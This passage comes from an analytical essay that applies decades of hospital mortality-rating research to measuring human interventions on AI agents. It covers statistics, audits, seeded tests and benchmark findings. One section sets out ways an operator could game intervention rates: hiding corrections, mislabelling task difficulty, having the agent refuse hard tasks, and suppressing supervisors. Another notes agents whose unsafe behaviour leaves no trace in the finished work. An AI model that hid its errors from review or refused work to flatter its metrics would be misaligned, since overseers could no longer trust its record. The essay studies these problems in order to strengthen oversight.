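Even among deployments of the same size and type, a hierarchical model will move its estimate for one dangerous deployment towards the average of the many safe ones. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals with 200 heart surgery patients each, including some hospitals with twice the average rate of death or major complications. The hierarchical model missed 90.6 percent of these bad hospitals, while an ordinary model missed 65.3 percent. But 38.9 percent of the hospitals that the ordinary model labelled as bad were really average, compared with 5.3 percent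 for the hierarchical model.

Glance and colleagues preferred the hierarchical model because they assumed that wrongly labelling an average hospital as bad does more harm than missing a bad one. That is reasonable if the label costs a hospital money. If the only consequence is that someone spends a day reading an agent's logs, missing a dangerous deployment is probably the worse mistake, and the operator may prefer the method with more false alarms. If a supervisor has to stop an agent from deleting customer records, that single intervention is enough reason to investigate without waiting for a statistical signal.

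### When to use a band or a flag instead of a rank

A ranking is defensible only if its order is unlikely to be due to chance. In the invented table, L almost certainly has a higher true rate than M, but the order of J and K could easily be wrong. Ranking all four would make both comparisons look equally certain.

When the differences between deployments could be due to chance, grouping them into bands is safer than ranking them. Medicare described each hospital as better than, worse than or no different from the national rate, and set aside those with too few cases. Operators should likewise set aside deployments with too few tasks. Otherwise J, with 20 tasks, would appear in the same middle band as a deployment with 20,000 tasks and a rate of exactly 2 percent, although almost nothing is known about J.

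A tiny difference can still move a hospital or deployment into a different band. In 2004–2005, Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge dropped from three stars to two because it needed four more of its 417 junior doctors to have signed up to a deal on working hours. Publishing the counts and limits beside each band lets readers see such cases.

Flagging a deployment for investigation is appropriate when it might have a problem but there is too little data to prove it. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (1997) recommends calculating the probability that a hospital's true death rate is above a chosen threshold, as in the last column of the invented table. Ash and colleagues suggested something similar for a federal rule that penalised hospitals whenever more patients returned within 30 days than predicted. Under that rule, a hospital with 11 readmissions against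 a prediction of 10 received the same penalty as one with 110 against 100. If a hospital's true rate matched the prediction, it would still have at least 11 readmissions about 42 percent of the time when 10 were predicted, and at least 110 about 17 percent of the time when 100 were predicted.

The probability needed for a flag should depend on what the flag leads to. An operator might review the logs of any deployment with at least a 50 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, which would include K and L, but require at least 95 percent before cancelling a contract, which would include only L. Unusually low rates deserve flags too, because the supervisors may have stopped monitoring the agents.

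England's health regulator used its indicators to choose which hospitals to inspect, but did not treat a bad score as proof of bad care. It also inspected some hospitals at random. Random checks are even more useful for agents, because supervisors who miss most of a poor agent's errors will rarely intervene, and neither a funnel plot nor a hierarchical model would then flag the agent.

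## Expect the number to change once it has consequences

A vendor that could lose a contract over its intervention rate has a reason to lower it. It can build a better agent, but it can also change which events count, how risky the work looks on paper, which tasks the agent accepts, or how readily supervisors step in. Hospitals have had a similar incentive to lower their reported death rates for more than 150 years. Researchers have documented many of the resulting changes in hospitals' figures, but seldom the motives behind them. The equivalents for agents described here are inferences from those cases and from how the rate is calculated, not documented practice.

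### Moving deaths and corrections out of the count

Florence Nightingale complained in 1863 that hospital statistics missed patients discharged "in a hopeless condition, to die immediately afterwards". As Iezzoni recounts, Nightingale knew of incurable patients who were discharged from one hospital and died in another within a day or two, which lowered the first hospital's death rate. Hospitals also counted deaths differently. A government report of the same year found that most included people who were dead on arrival, but many did not. Some left out anyone who died within 24 hours of admission, reasoning that the patient had already been dying.

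Hospitals in Cleveland may have done something similar in the 1990s, discharging dying patients sooner to protect their figures after a local programme began to publish their death rates. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of 27 studies, reports that for most conditions, deaths in hospital fell but deaths soon after discharge rose. For stroke, deaths within 30 days increased. American hospital stays were getting shorter anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove intent.

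After the United States began penalizing hospitals for readmissions, their readmission figures improved. Critics argued that observation stays explained part of the improvement, because a returning patient who is kept under observation without being formally admitted does not count as a readmission. They also pointed to fuller coding of patients' illnesses, which raised the number of readmissions predicted. Both changes can have causes unrelated to the penalties, too.

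An operator could move corrections out of the count in the same way. A supervisor might wait for the agent to finish, close the session and then repair the work by hand, leaving no intervention in the session's log. The operator could also count reversals for only a week after each action instead of 30 days. A rise in repairs outside the session while recorded interventions fall would be a sign that corrections are being moved. Code repositories usually keep their own change histories, so an auditor could search them for agents' changes that a person overwrote soon after a session closed.

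### Making patients and tasks look riskier

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, in December 1990. Between 1989 and 1992, the state's adjusted death rate fell by 41 percent, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. But the actual death rate fell by only 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent, according to figures in Campanella and colleagues' review. If the adjustment used the same model throughout, its predicted deaths per patient must have risen by about a third.

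Surgeons might have operated on sicker patients, or hospitals might have recorded more of their patients' illnesses. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld argued in 1995 that fuller recording explained part of New York's improvement. Medicare data on older patients make this plausible. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that bypass patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery fell in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states that published detailed results, but rose in other states overall. This is evidence against a large increase in real illness, although the finding covers only older patients and combines the two states.

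*Using Medicare claims data to assess provider quality for CABG surgery*, a study of 13,577 New York bypass patients from 1991 and 1992, reports that hospitals' administrative records listed some complications of the operation as illnesses the patient already had. A hospital's own mistakes could therefore raise its expected number of deaths.

In England, the dispute was about palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure a disease. Patients who receive it are more likely to die, so recording more patients as palliative raises expected deaths and lowers the ratio. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths. If it relabels 200 patients as palliative and each one's predicted risk of death rises from 20 to 70 percent as a result, expected deaths rise to 1,100. The ratio falls from 100 to 91, even though the same patients died.

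In 2007 the rules changed to let hospitals apply the palliative label to patients with incurable conditions. Brian Jarman, who helped develop England's hospital mortality ratio, told a public inquiry that three trusts in the West Midlands had sharply increased their use of the label during 2008. HSJ, a magazine for health-service managers, reported in 2011 that use of the label had reached about 30 percent at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40 percent at George Eliot and 78 percent at Walsall. Jarman called this a "concerted effort" that amounted to "removing deaths". The jump came a year after the rule change, just as the regulator began investigating Mid Staffordshire. The timing is suspicious, but it is circumstantial evidence of motive.

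A rating based on such records can be badly wrong. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reported that the ratings company Dr Foster had placed Mid Staffordshire ninth in England for safety in the same year that the regulator called it "appalling". The trust's death ratio for broken hips was 19.87, against a national average of 100, and every other hospital in the top 30 had a figure more than twice as high. A result so much better than everyone else's is a reason to check the records before concluding that the care was good.

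An operator could make its agent look better by labelling routine tasks as hard. In the earlier invented example, mislabelling half of the routine tasks cut the observed-to-expected ratio from 1.00 to 0.75. The mislabelling would also be visible in the data, because the added easy tasks would lower the hard class's intervention rate from 5 to about 3.7 percent while total interventions stayed at 300. A better agent could also lower the rate for hard tasks, but then the total would normally fall. An independent reviewer could check by relabelling a sample from the original requests.

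### Turning away hard cases

Surgeons can also improve their figures by avoiding the patients most likely to die. Adjusting for how ill patients are should remove this advantage, but surgeons know things that the records leave out. The records may list two patients as diabetic when one has a far more severe case. Dranove and colleagues add that a few bad results may hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a few unexpectedly good ones help it. A cautious surgeon might therefore avoid risky patients even if the adjustment is right on average.

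To test this, they compared Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons usually plan bypass operations in advance and can choose their patients, whereas people having a heart attack generally go to hospital whatever the reports say. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, measured by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become less ill, so healthier local populations do not explain the change.

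Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points after publication, from a base of 9.4 percent. The evidence that more of them died is weaker, because mortality rose significantly in only one of two versions of the analysis.

Some of the shift may have helped patients. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were healthier than before, so very ill patients may have moved to hospitals better equipped to treat them.

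Surgeons have acknowledged avoiding risk. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66 percent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less willing to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state did not publish results. In Massachusetts, after the state publicly identified hospitals with too many deaths following artery-opening procedures, the predicted risk of those hospitals' patients fell by 18 percent relative to other hospitals'. The drop is also consistent with avoidance, though less complete records could have the same effect.

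Other evidence from Massachusetts is more reassuring. DAIC (2018), a cardiology magazine, reported that the number of bypass operations fell less there than nationally between 2002 and 2014. If surgeons had turned away many patients, the number should have fallen faster, but they could have replaced very ill patients with healthier ones without changing the total.

An operator could lower its intervention rate by having its agent refuse the tasks that people most often correct, much as safety drivers might leave self-driving mode off near difficult spots. Refusal is sometimes safer, since a person can do the task instead. But a buyer with hard tasks would learn nothing useful from the lower rate. Signs of this practice would be that the tasks the agent completes get easier and that it declines a growing share of requests or passes them to staff.

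### Discouraging the intervention itself

Intervention rates face another kind of pressure because supervisors decide whether to intervene. The nearest parallel is hospital incident reporting. Howell and colleagues found somewhat less reporting in English hospitals where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents. An operator could similarly reduce interventions by criticising supervisors who delay work, or by setting its software to approve any request that nobody answers within a minute.

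Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are unsafe. Supervisors stop 120 of the unsafe actions and 80 safe ones. A manager then complains about delays. Over the next 10,000 actions, 200 are again unsafe, but the supervisors stop only 60 of those and 40 safe ones. Interventions fall from 200 to 100, while the number of unsafe actions that aren't stopped rises from 80 to 140.

The clearest sign of manipulation would be a lower catch rate on seeded tests. An auditor could also look for approvals given by a timer or too quickly for anyone to have read the request. Removing prompts is not by itself evidence of manipulation, since Claude Code's change of default also reduced the number of actions that people could refuse.

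### Plot observed and expected events separately

An observed-to-expected ratio can change because the observed number changed or because the expected number did, so an analyst should plot both. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for an English trust with hospitals in Shrewsbury and Telford. The trust's ratio had risen from 99 in 2008–09 to 118 in 2009–10, which marked it as having significantly more deaths than expected.

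Observed deaths had stayed fairly stable at both hospitals. Expected deaths had fallen, especially at the Princess Royal in Telford, where they were below the three-year average for ten months in a row. That hospital's ratio rose from 105 to 130.

The fall in expected deaths could mean that patients were less ill, in which case a steady number of deaths would be worrying, or that staff were recording fewer of their illnesses. The patients' average age and the share of emergencies had hardly changed, and patients at the Princess Royal were staying longer, which does not suggest better health. But staff there were recording fewer diagnoses per patient. Mohammed and Stevens concluded that this explained part of the rise, though they could not say how much.

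Fewer recorded diagnoses cannot fully explain the trust's ratio. At the Royal Shrewsbury, the ratio rose from 95 to 110 even though staff had begun recording more diagnoses. The trust's own review of case notes found no significant concerns about care.

People have disputed how much recording affects the ratio. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that Jarman and Dr Foster maintained that the number of recorded diagnoses has no significant effect. Yet a graph from Jarman's own unit suggested that a hospital with 2.5 codes per patient would score 15 to 20 points higher than one with about six.

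National figures suggest that recording had a real but limited effect. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) reports a 24 percent fall in England's mortality index. Observed deaths per admission fell by 15 percent and expected deaths rose by 15 percent, while the share of patients with other recorded illnesses grew from 26 to 35 percent. When the researchers left those illnesses out of the model, the index still fell by 18 percent. Separate audits of heart attacks, strokes and broken hips also showed fewer deaths in hospital, so some of the improvement was probably real.

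The same plots would help with agents. The next table shows the inferred effect of each change, with everything else held constant.

| What changed | Observed interventions | Expected interventions | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer errors | Fall | Unchanged | Unsafe actions found in random audits |
| Supervisors hold back, or software approves by default | Fall | Unchanged | Catch rate on seeded tests |
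| People make corrections outside the session | Fall | Unchanged | Change histories in other systems |
| The operator labels routine tasks as hard | Unchanged | Rise | Independent labels for a sample of tasks |
| The agent refuses hard tasks | Fall | Fall | Requests declined or handed to staff |

Three of these changes produce identical plots, including the only one that makes the agent safer. Plotting the two numbers separately can reveal relabelling, but it cannot show whether the agent improved or the supervisor became less inclined to intervene.

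### Honest changes in recording

A change in recording can distort a ratio even if nobody intended it to. The Shropshire trust had nothing to gain from records that made it look dangerous, so its lapse was almost certainly unintentional. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) describes another change made without any intent to distort the ratio. Some English trusts now submit data on same-day emergency care to a different national dataset, which removes those patients from the mortality calculation and may raise the trusts' ratios.

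Payment can also change records. American hospitals receive more money for patients they code as more severely ill. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* compared severity coding from 2012 to 2016 with separate measures of illness. Severe codes became more common, but patients' other illnesses increased in only four of 20 groups of conditions, too few to account for the growth. Fuller coding might be more accurate, more profitable or both, and it would affect a mortality ratio even if nobody was trying to change the ratio.

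The spread of palliative coding in England is similarly hard to interpret. The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’* reported that the share of deaths with a palliative code rose nationally from 3.3 percent in 2006–07 to 16.4 percent in 2012–13. At the trust that runs Lister Hospital, it rose from about 10 percent in 2008 to 43.5 percent. The trust denied hiding poor care. Hospitals may have recorded too few palliative patients before, so a large rise alone does not show that the new figure is wrong.

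An analyst can correct a distorted figure without deciding why it changed. The analyst would need more evidence to accuse an operator of deception, such as instructions telling staff to distort the figure, or a sudden improvement in the rate just before a contract review while independent records of the work stayed the same.

### Which defences would work

A fixed definition prevents an operator from quietly narrowing what counts as an intervention. Reviewers also need worked examples, because California found that companies applied the same rule differently. Analysts should also fix the reference rates used to calculate expected interventions. Jacques and colleagues used a single model for their whole study period because recalculating it each year would have hidden changes over time. If the definition has to change, the operator can report the rate under both versions for a few months.

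Another option is to leave an unreliable label out of the adjustment. NHS Digital doesn't adjust its mortality figure for palliative care because trusts record it so differently. Instead, it publishes the share of palliative patients beside the figure. This removes the reward for overusing the label, but a hospital that cares for many dying patients will look worse than it should. For agents, an analyst could leave out the operator's own difficulty labels and publish the share of "hard" tasks separately.

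Excluding the riskiest cases from a published rate can reduce the incentive to avoid them. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* describes evidence that heart attack patients in shock were less likely to receive artery-opening procedures in states that published results. Leivaditis and colleagues report that excluding such patients from the published death rates reduced this avoidance. But a hospital or an operator could also classify its failures as excluded cases, so someone independent has to decide which cases qualify.

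Inconvenient events are harder to delete when a third party holds the records. England's mortality index addresses Nightingale's complaint by counting deaths up to 30 days after discharge and taking the dates from the Office for National Statistics, so a hospital cannot improve its figure by discharging patients shortly before they die. An outside body could similarly keep a complete copy of an agent's logs, including tasks the agent refused. It would still need access to other systems to find repairs made by hand, and it could not use logs to find interventions that supervisors were afraid to make.

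Random audits can find false labels and missing events if the auditor chooses the sample. If an auditor finds no false labels in 60 randomly chosen tasks, the upper limit on the share mislabelled is about 5 percent by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 tasks with no false labels.

Discouraged supervisors are harder to detect by audit. In the invented example, the number of unsafe actions that supervisors missed rose from 80 to 140, out of nearly 10,000 uninterrupted actions. An audit of 500 uninterrupted actions would find about four unsafe ones before the manager's complaint and seven afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deliberately planting 50 unsafe actions would be more informative, because supervisors would catch about 30 before the complaint and 15 after it.

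Reports should therefore pair the intervention rate with a measure that gets worse when people suppress interventions. The best one is probably the catch rate on seeded tests. An operator could inflate that rate too by warning supervisors when tests are due, so an outside body should choose the timing and content. Later reversals are also a useful measure, but they take weeks to accumulate and don't include errors that nobody notices.

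### Whether publication improves care anyway

Some distortion would be acceptable if publication made hospitals safer. The best-known evidence that it can comes from New York. The adjusted death rate fell most in the group of hospitals where it had been highest, from 7.12 to 2.77 percent. Some of that drop was probably the recovery that usually follows an unlucky year, but the rate also fell in the best group, from 2.72 to 2.19 percent.

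Comparing New York with other states gives stronger evidence, since bypass surgery was becoming safer everywhere. Among Medicare patients, unadjusted deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent in New York and 19 percent nationwide. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that the researchers called the trend "profound". Fuller coding cannot explain a fall in unadjusted deaths, and discharging patients early does not remove deaths from a 30-day count. Avoiding very ill patients could still explain part of the fall.

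Of the 27 studies in Campanella and colleagues' review, 14 found improvement with public reporting, nine found no significant effect, three had mixed results, and only Dranove and colleagues found harm. Pooling ten studies gave a 15 percent lower risk of death. But the results varied greatly, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. Many studies only compared the same hospitals before and after publication. One of these concluded that Cleveland's programme had lowered mortality, but a separate study found that deaths had fallen no faster in Cleveland than in the rest of Ohio.

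Ontario's experience suggests that hospitals may benefit from comparison without publicity. Adjusted deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 29 percent after hospitals began receiving confidential reports, and deaths in hospital fell faster than elsewhere in Canada. Deaths did not fall further when the reports became public. Campanella and colleagues count this study as positive, but it is stronger evidence for measurement and feedback than for publication. Hospitals may also have made the easiest improvements first, leaving less for publicity to achieve.

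Publishing ratings doesn't seem to work mainly by helping patients choose. A study of New York data from 1989 to 2002, reported by MDedge, found no effect on hospitals' market share, although poorly rated surgeons were more likely to retire or stop practising. Patients could have benefited from the reports, since those who picked a top-rated hospital or surgeon were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter.

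The case for publishing intervention rates is weaker than the case for publishing hospital death rates. A hospital under pressure to reduce deaths shares that goal with its patients, even if it sometimes cheats. An operator under pressure to reduce interventions may do so by leaving more errors uncorrected, without breaking any rule. Confidential comparisons would let operators learn from one another with less of that pressure, but buyers wouldn't see them. If operators do publish intervention rates, they should publish independently measured catch rates alongside them, so that buyers can see when a lower rate comes from weaker supervision.

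## Check the rate against harm and collect what a fair comparison needs

Even if an operator counts interventions honestly, adjusts for the difficulty of the work and collects enough data to rule out luck, the resulting rate could still have little connection with harm. Researchers have tested the equivalent connection for hospital death rates by asking how many deaths better care would have prevented, and whether hospitals with high adjusted death rates had more of those deaths.

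### Few hospital deaths are preventable

Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, split each hospital's death rate into two parts: deaths that even the best care could not have prevented, and deaths that resulted from poor care. Differences in preventable deaths can explain only a limited share, Q², of the differences between hospitals' adjusted death rates:

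$$Q^2 \le \frac{(\xi\, c_V / c_M)^2}{1-R^2}$$

Here ξ is the average share of deaths that are preventable, and R² is the share of the variation in death rates that case-mix adjustment removes. c<sub>V</sub> is the standard deviation of the preventable death rate between hospitals, divided by its mean, and c<sub>M</sub> is the same measure for the total death rate. The top of the fraction is the variation from preventable deaths, and the bottom is the variation left after adjustment.

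Girling and colleagues took their values from earlier studies: 6 percent of deaths preventable, c<sub>V</sub> of 0.4, c<sub>M</sub> of 0.2 and R² of 0.8. The numerator is then (0.06 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2)², or 0.0144, and the denominator is 0.2. Preventable deaths therefore explain at most about 7 percent of the differences in adjusted death rates.

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals and its regulator investigates the 2.5 percent with the highest adjusted mortality. Under the model, at most 9 percent of those 25 hospitals, or about two, would also be among the 25 with the worst preventable mortality. If 15 percent of deaths were preventable, the limit would rise to 30 percent, or about seven hospitals. This test is strict, since an investigated hospital with the 30th worst preventable mortality would count as a false alarm, but the 7 percent figure does not depend on that cut-off.

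Nobody had directly measured how much preventable mortality varies between hospitals, so the value of 0.4 for c<sub>V</sub> is the weakest part of the calculation. It already implies a fourfold difference between hospitals near the top and bottom of the range. To reach the 30 percent limit with only 6 percent of deaths preventable, c<sub>V</sub> would have to be 1.0. The researchers doubted that hospitals vary this much, because the worst of 20 random hospitals would then have, on average, more than 15 times the preventable death rate of the best.

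Later evidence makes the ratio look worse. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and estimated that 3.1 percent were preventable. With that value in the formula and the others unchanged, preventable deaths could explain only about 2 percent of the differences.

The same problem arises with agents if few interventions stop an unsafe action, because a small change in users' habits can then affect the rate more than a doubling of the dangerous cases. In a hypothetical deployment, people intervene 200 times in 10,000 actions, and 12 of those interventions stop something unsafe. If the number of unsafe actions they stop doubled to 24, the total would rise to 212. If users instead changed their minds or lost patience 10 percent more often, the other 188 interventions would become about 207, and the total would rise to 219.

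Counting only the interventions that stopped something unsafe removes the irrelevant ones but still leaves out the errors that supervisors missed. California made a similar choice when it replaced disengagements with narrower events such as system failures. In the invented deployments A and B, which both have an intervention rate of 1.3 percent, supervisors stopped 80 unsafe actions in A and 56 in B. B looks safer on the narrower count, although supervisors missed 344 errors there and only 20 in A.

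### What doctors found in 3,400 patient records

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, looked for a link between avoidable deaths and adjusted death rates in real hospitals. They selected 34 English hospital trusts with a wide range of adjusted death rates, ten in 2009 and 24 in 2012–13, and drew 100 deaths at random from each. Sixty-seven experienced doctors reviewed the records, each at trusts with which they had no previous connection. When they found a problem in care that had contributed to a death, they rated how likely the death was to have been avoidable on a six-point scale. The researchers counted a death as avoidable if the doctors judged that likelihood to be above 50 percent.

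The doctors judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths avoidable, or 3.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 4.3 percent. This share was barely higher in trusts with higher adjusted death rates. On the usual scale, where 100 means as many deaths as expected, a trust that scored 115 would have an avoidable share only 0.3 percentage points higher than one that scored 105. The interval for that difference ran from −0.2 to 0.7 points, so it could be due to chance.

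If all ten extra deaths at the trust that scored 115 had been avoidable, its avoidable share would have been about eight percentage points higher. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors did not consider most of the extra deaths at trusts with high ratios to be avoidable. It does not rule out a modest connection, because its interval includes 0.5, which Hogan and colleagues had named as the smallest value that would matter clinically.

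When two doctors independently reviewed the same 486 deaths, their judgements agreed only moderately (kappa 0.45). If doctors missed avoidable deaths at every trust, the measured difference between trusts would have been too small. The doctors also knew which trust they were visiting and could have looked up its death rate, which could have made the connection look stronger than it was.

The avoidable share also fell from 5.2 percent in 2009 to 3.0 percent in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but the second group of reviewers also recorded sicker patients, was probably more aware of orders not to resuscitate, and answered a slightly different question. Hogan and colleagues also suggest that doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise other doctors. An agent operator comparing this year's audit with one from three years ago would face the same uncertainty.

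### Mid Staffordshire and the smoke alarm

In *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, Richard Lilford and Peter Pronovost opposed using death rates to rank hospitals or even to decide which ones a regulator should investigate. They accepted that comparing death rates can lead to discoveries, but argued that an official investigation is itself a punishment and that investigators who expect to find faults usually will. They preferred to audit whether staff follow good practice. If an audit finds that patients are not getting anticoagulants before hip replacements, the hospital knows what to fix, whereas a high death rate does not show where the problem is.

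Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, defended the ratio as a cheap screening tool for use alongside other measures. Their main example was Mid Staffordshire, the English trust that became notorious for neglecting patients. In April 2007 the ratings company Dr Foster published a ratio of 127 for the trust. The trust put much of its effort into finding out whether poor record-keeping was the cause. After repeated alerts about high mortality and a campaign by local people, the regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found that poor care had led to unnecessary deaths. In its annual ratings, which relied heavily on trusts' self-assessments, the regulator had rated the trust "good" or "fair".

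The example also shows how a falling ratio can mislead. Mid Staffordshire's ratio peaked at 138 in early 2006 and then fell steadily, even though the hospital was still failing its patients and its raw death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Expected deaths had risen, which Bottle and colleagues attribute partly to changes in how staff recorded illnesses.

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) concluded that attention to death rates had helped to expose the failures, but that persistent complaints from patients and their families had mattered more. It criticised the regional health authority for concentrating on flaws in the statistics without also checking whether patients were at risk. In its view, a high mortality ratio should lead to a review of care, but a low one offers little reassurance.

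The inquiry's chairman, Robert Francis, also rejected using the ratio to count victims. Newspapers had reported that up to 1,200 people died because of poor care. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* (2013) explains that a mortality ratio cannot establish this, because judging whether a death was avoidable requires reading the patient's notes. Similarly, a deployment with 50 more interventions than expected did not necessarily have 50 more unsafe actions.

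Critics of the ratio disputed that Mid Staffordshire had vindicated it. In *The findings of the Mid-Staffordshire Inquiry*, Mohammed, Lilford and colleagues (2013) argued that one bad hospital cannot prove that a screening test works. They estimated that 10 in 11 alarms were false and that 10 in 11 poorly performing hospitals escaped attention. Their logic is sound, because testing an alarm also requires checking the hospitals it did not flag. Lilford and Pronovost had already suggested that other hospitals might have looked equally bad under the same scrutiny.

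Both sides had ties to organisations with an interest in the findings. Dr Foster, which sold monitoring services to hospitals, was the main funder of Bottle and colleagues' research unit. The regional health authority, which oversaw six trusts with high ratios, had commissioned Lilford and Mohammed to study the measure.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined what happened after alerts about high mortality for particular conditions or operations. The regulator asked trusts to investigate 154 of the alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. Trusts found care that they could improve in 69 percent of these cases, and in 25 percent they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts, so these figures can't show whether the alerts identified worse care. A typical investigation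 covered 24 patients, and most hospitals could probably find something to improve in 24 sets of notes. Trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition also reported poor care less often than trusts with single alerts (52 percent against 75 percent), which is hard to explain if more alerts mean worse care.

England still uses an overall mortality indicator. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) describes a high result as a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation and warns that the indicator does not measure quality of care. Hogan and colleagues thought nobody should use the ratio even as a smoke alarm until someone had tested it for that purpose.

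The critics' case against ranking hospitals by this ratio is stronger than the defenders' case for it, and auditing practice directly, as the critics prefer, would work well for agents. The defenders are right that officials should check on patients before explaining away a high figure. For an agent, that check could take as little as a day of reading logs, so even a fairly unreliable alarm may be worth having. But an alarm triggered by high intervention rates would not distinguish B from A, because their rates are the same.

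### Review a sample of the actions nobody stopped

Telling A from B requires auditing the actions that supervisors let through. An auditor would draw a random sample of these actions and ask reviewers whether a careful supervisor who knew all the facts would have stopped each one. The table shows the expected results for samples of 500 actions.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted actions | 9,870 | 9,872 |
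| Unsafe actions among them | 20 | 344 |
| Unsafe actions expected in a sample of 500 | about 1 | about 17 |
| 95% interval for the unsafe share, if the sample contains that many | under 0.01% to 1.1% | 2.0% to 5.4% |
| Escaped errors implied by the interval | 1 to about 110 | about 200 to 530 |

The two intervals do not overlap, so the audit would show that more errors escape in B, but it would give only a rough idea of how many escape in A. There is about a 35 percent chance that A's sample would contain no unsafe actions, and the auditor could then say only that the unsafe share was probably below 0.6 percent.

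Detecting smaller differences requires much larger samples. Suppose 0.2 percent of uninterrupted actions are unsafe in one deployment and 0.4 percent are in another. An auditor would have to review roughly 12,000 uninterrupted actions from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The British government once planned to rank English hospitals by avoidable deaths using samples that were far too small. It proposed to review 2,000 deaths a year across about 160 hospitals, or around 13 per hospital. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, pointed out that the reviews would find less than one avoidable death per hospital on average. Even if half of the reviewed deaths were avoidable and all the hospitals were equally good, the worst-looking hospital would typically have 5.5 times as many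 avoidable deaths as the best-looking one.

Abel and Lyratzopoulos also objected to classifying each death as either avoidable or not. If 100 deaths each had a 20 percent chance of being avoidable, about 20 would be avoidable, but a 50 percent cut-off would count none. If each had a 60 percent chance, the cut-off would count all 100, although only about 60 would be avoidable. Reviewers of an agent's actions should therefore record how likely each action is to be unsafe, and the auditor should average those probabilities.

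Reviewers' mistakes matter most when unsafe actions are rare. If reviewers recognise 80 percent of unsafe actions but wrongly flag 1 percent of safe ones, they would flag about six actions in A's sample and 19 in B's. A's unsafe share would look nearly six times its true value, and B would look about three times as bad as A when it is really 17 times as bad. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* warns that earlier studies may have overestimated preventable deaths because they did not allow for poor agreement between reviewers.

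One remedy is to have a second person check every flagged action. Hogan and colleagues did this by having an expert discuss each possibly avoidable death with the reviewer. An auditor can also measure how often reviewers catch unsafe actions and how often they wrongly flag safe ones by mixing in actions already known to be safe or unsafe.

As with the coding of interventions, the same people should review both deployments without seeing the companies' names. They should also not know whether the supervisor stopped an action or whether harm followed. The auditor can hide the supervisor's decision by adding some interrupted actions to the sample and cutting each record off before the intervention. Reviewing the actions in random order makes tiredness and practice affect A and B equally. Hogan and colleagues thought that hiding a hospital's identity would be expensive because case records mention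 it so often. Software could remove many company names from an agent's logs, but the names of internal tools and projects might still identify the company.

Reviewers also need to see more than the finished work. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out office and computer tasks, 4,461 runs involved unsafe behaviour. In 818 of those runs, the delivered result contained no evidence of the unsafe behaviour, and the agent completed the task in 810 of the 818.

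Sometimes even the full record of the agent's steps is not enough to judge harm, because the danger depends on the state of other systems. Sending a promotional message may look routine unless the reviewer can see that the customers have opted out. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an audit of a marketing agent in which the auditors reconstructed the state of the system, replayed each flagged action in a sandbox, and applied fixed rules to decide whether it would have broken a policy. This method makes the verdicts less dependent on opinion, but it only works for harms that someone has written a rule for.

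### Why flagged sessions are a poor substitute

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged comes close to such an audit. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. At Anthropic's percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have slightly more harmful sessions, even though the percentage of its flagged sessions that were harmful was less than half as high.

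The ranking reverses if auto-mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. That could happen because the agent works for longer without interruption in auto mode, so each session has more chances to trigger a flag. The safety systems might also flag dangerous attempts that the automated check then blocked. Those sessions would add to the number flagged without adding any harm, which would lower auto mode's percentage. If auto-mode sessions were instead less likely to be flagged, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears from the published figures.

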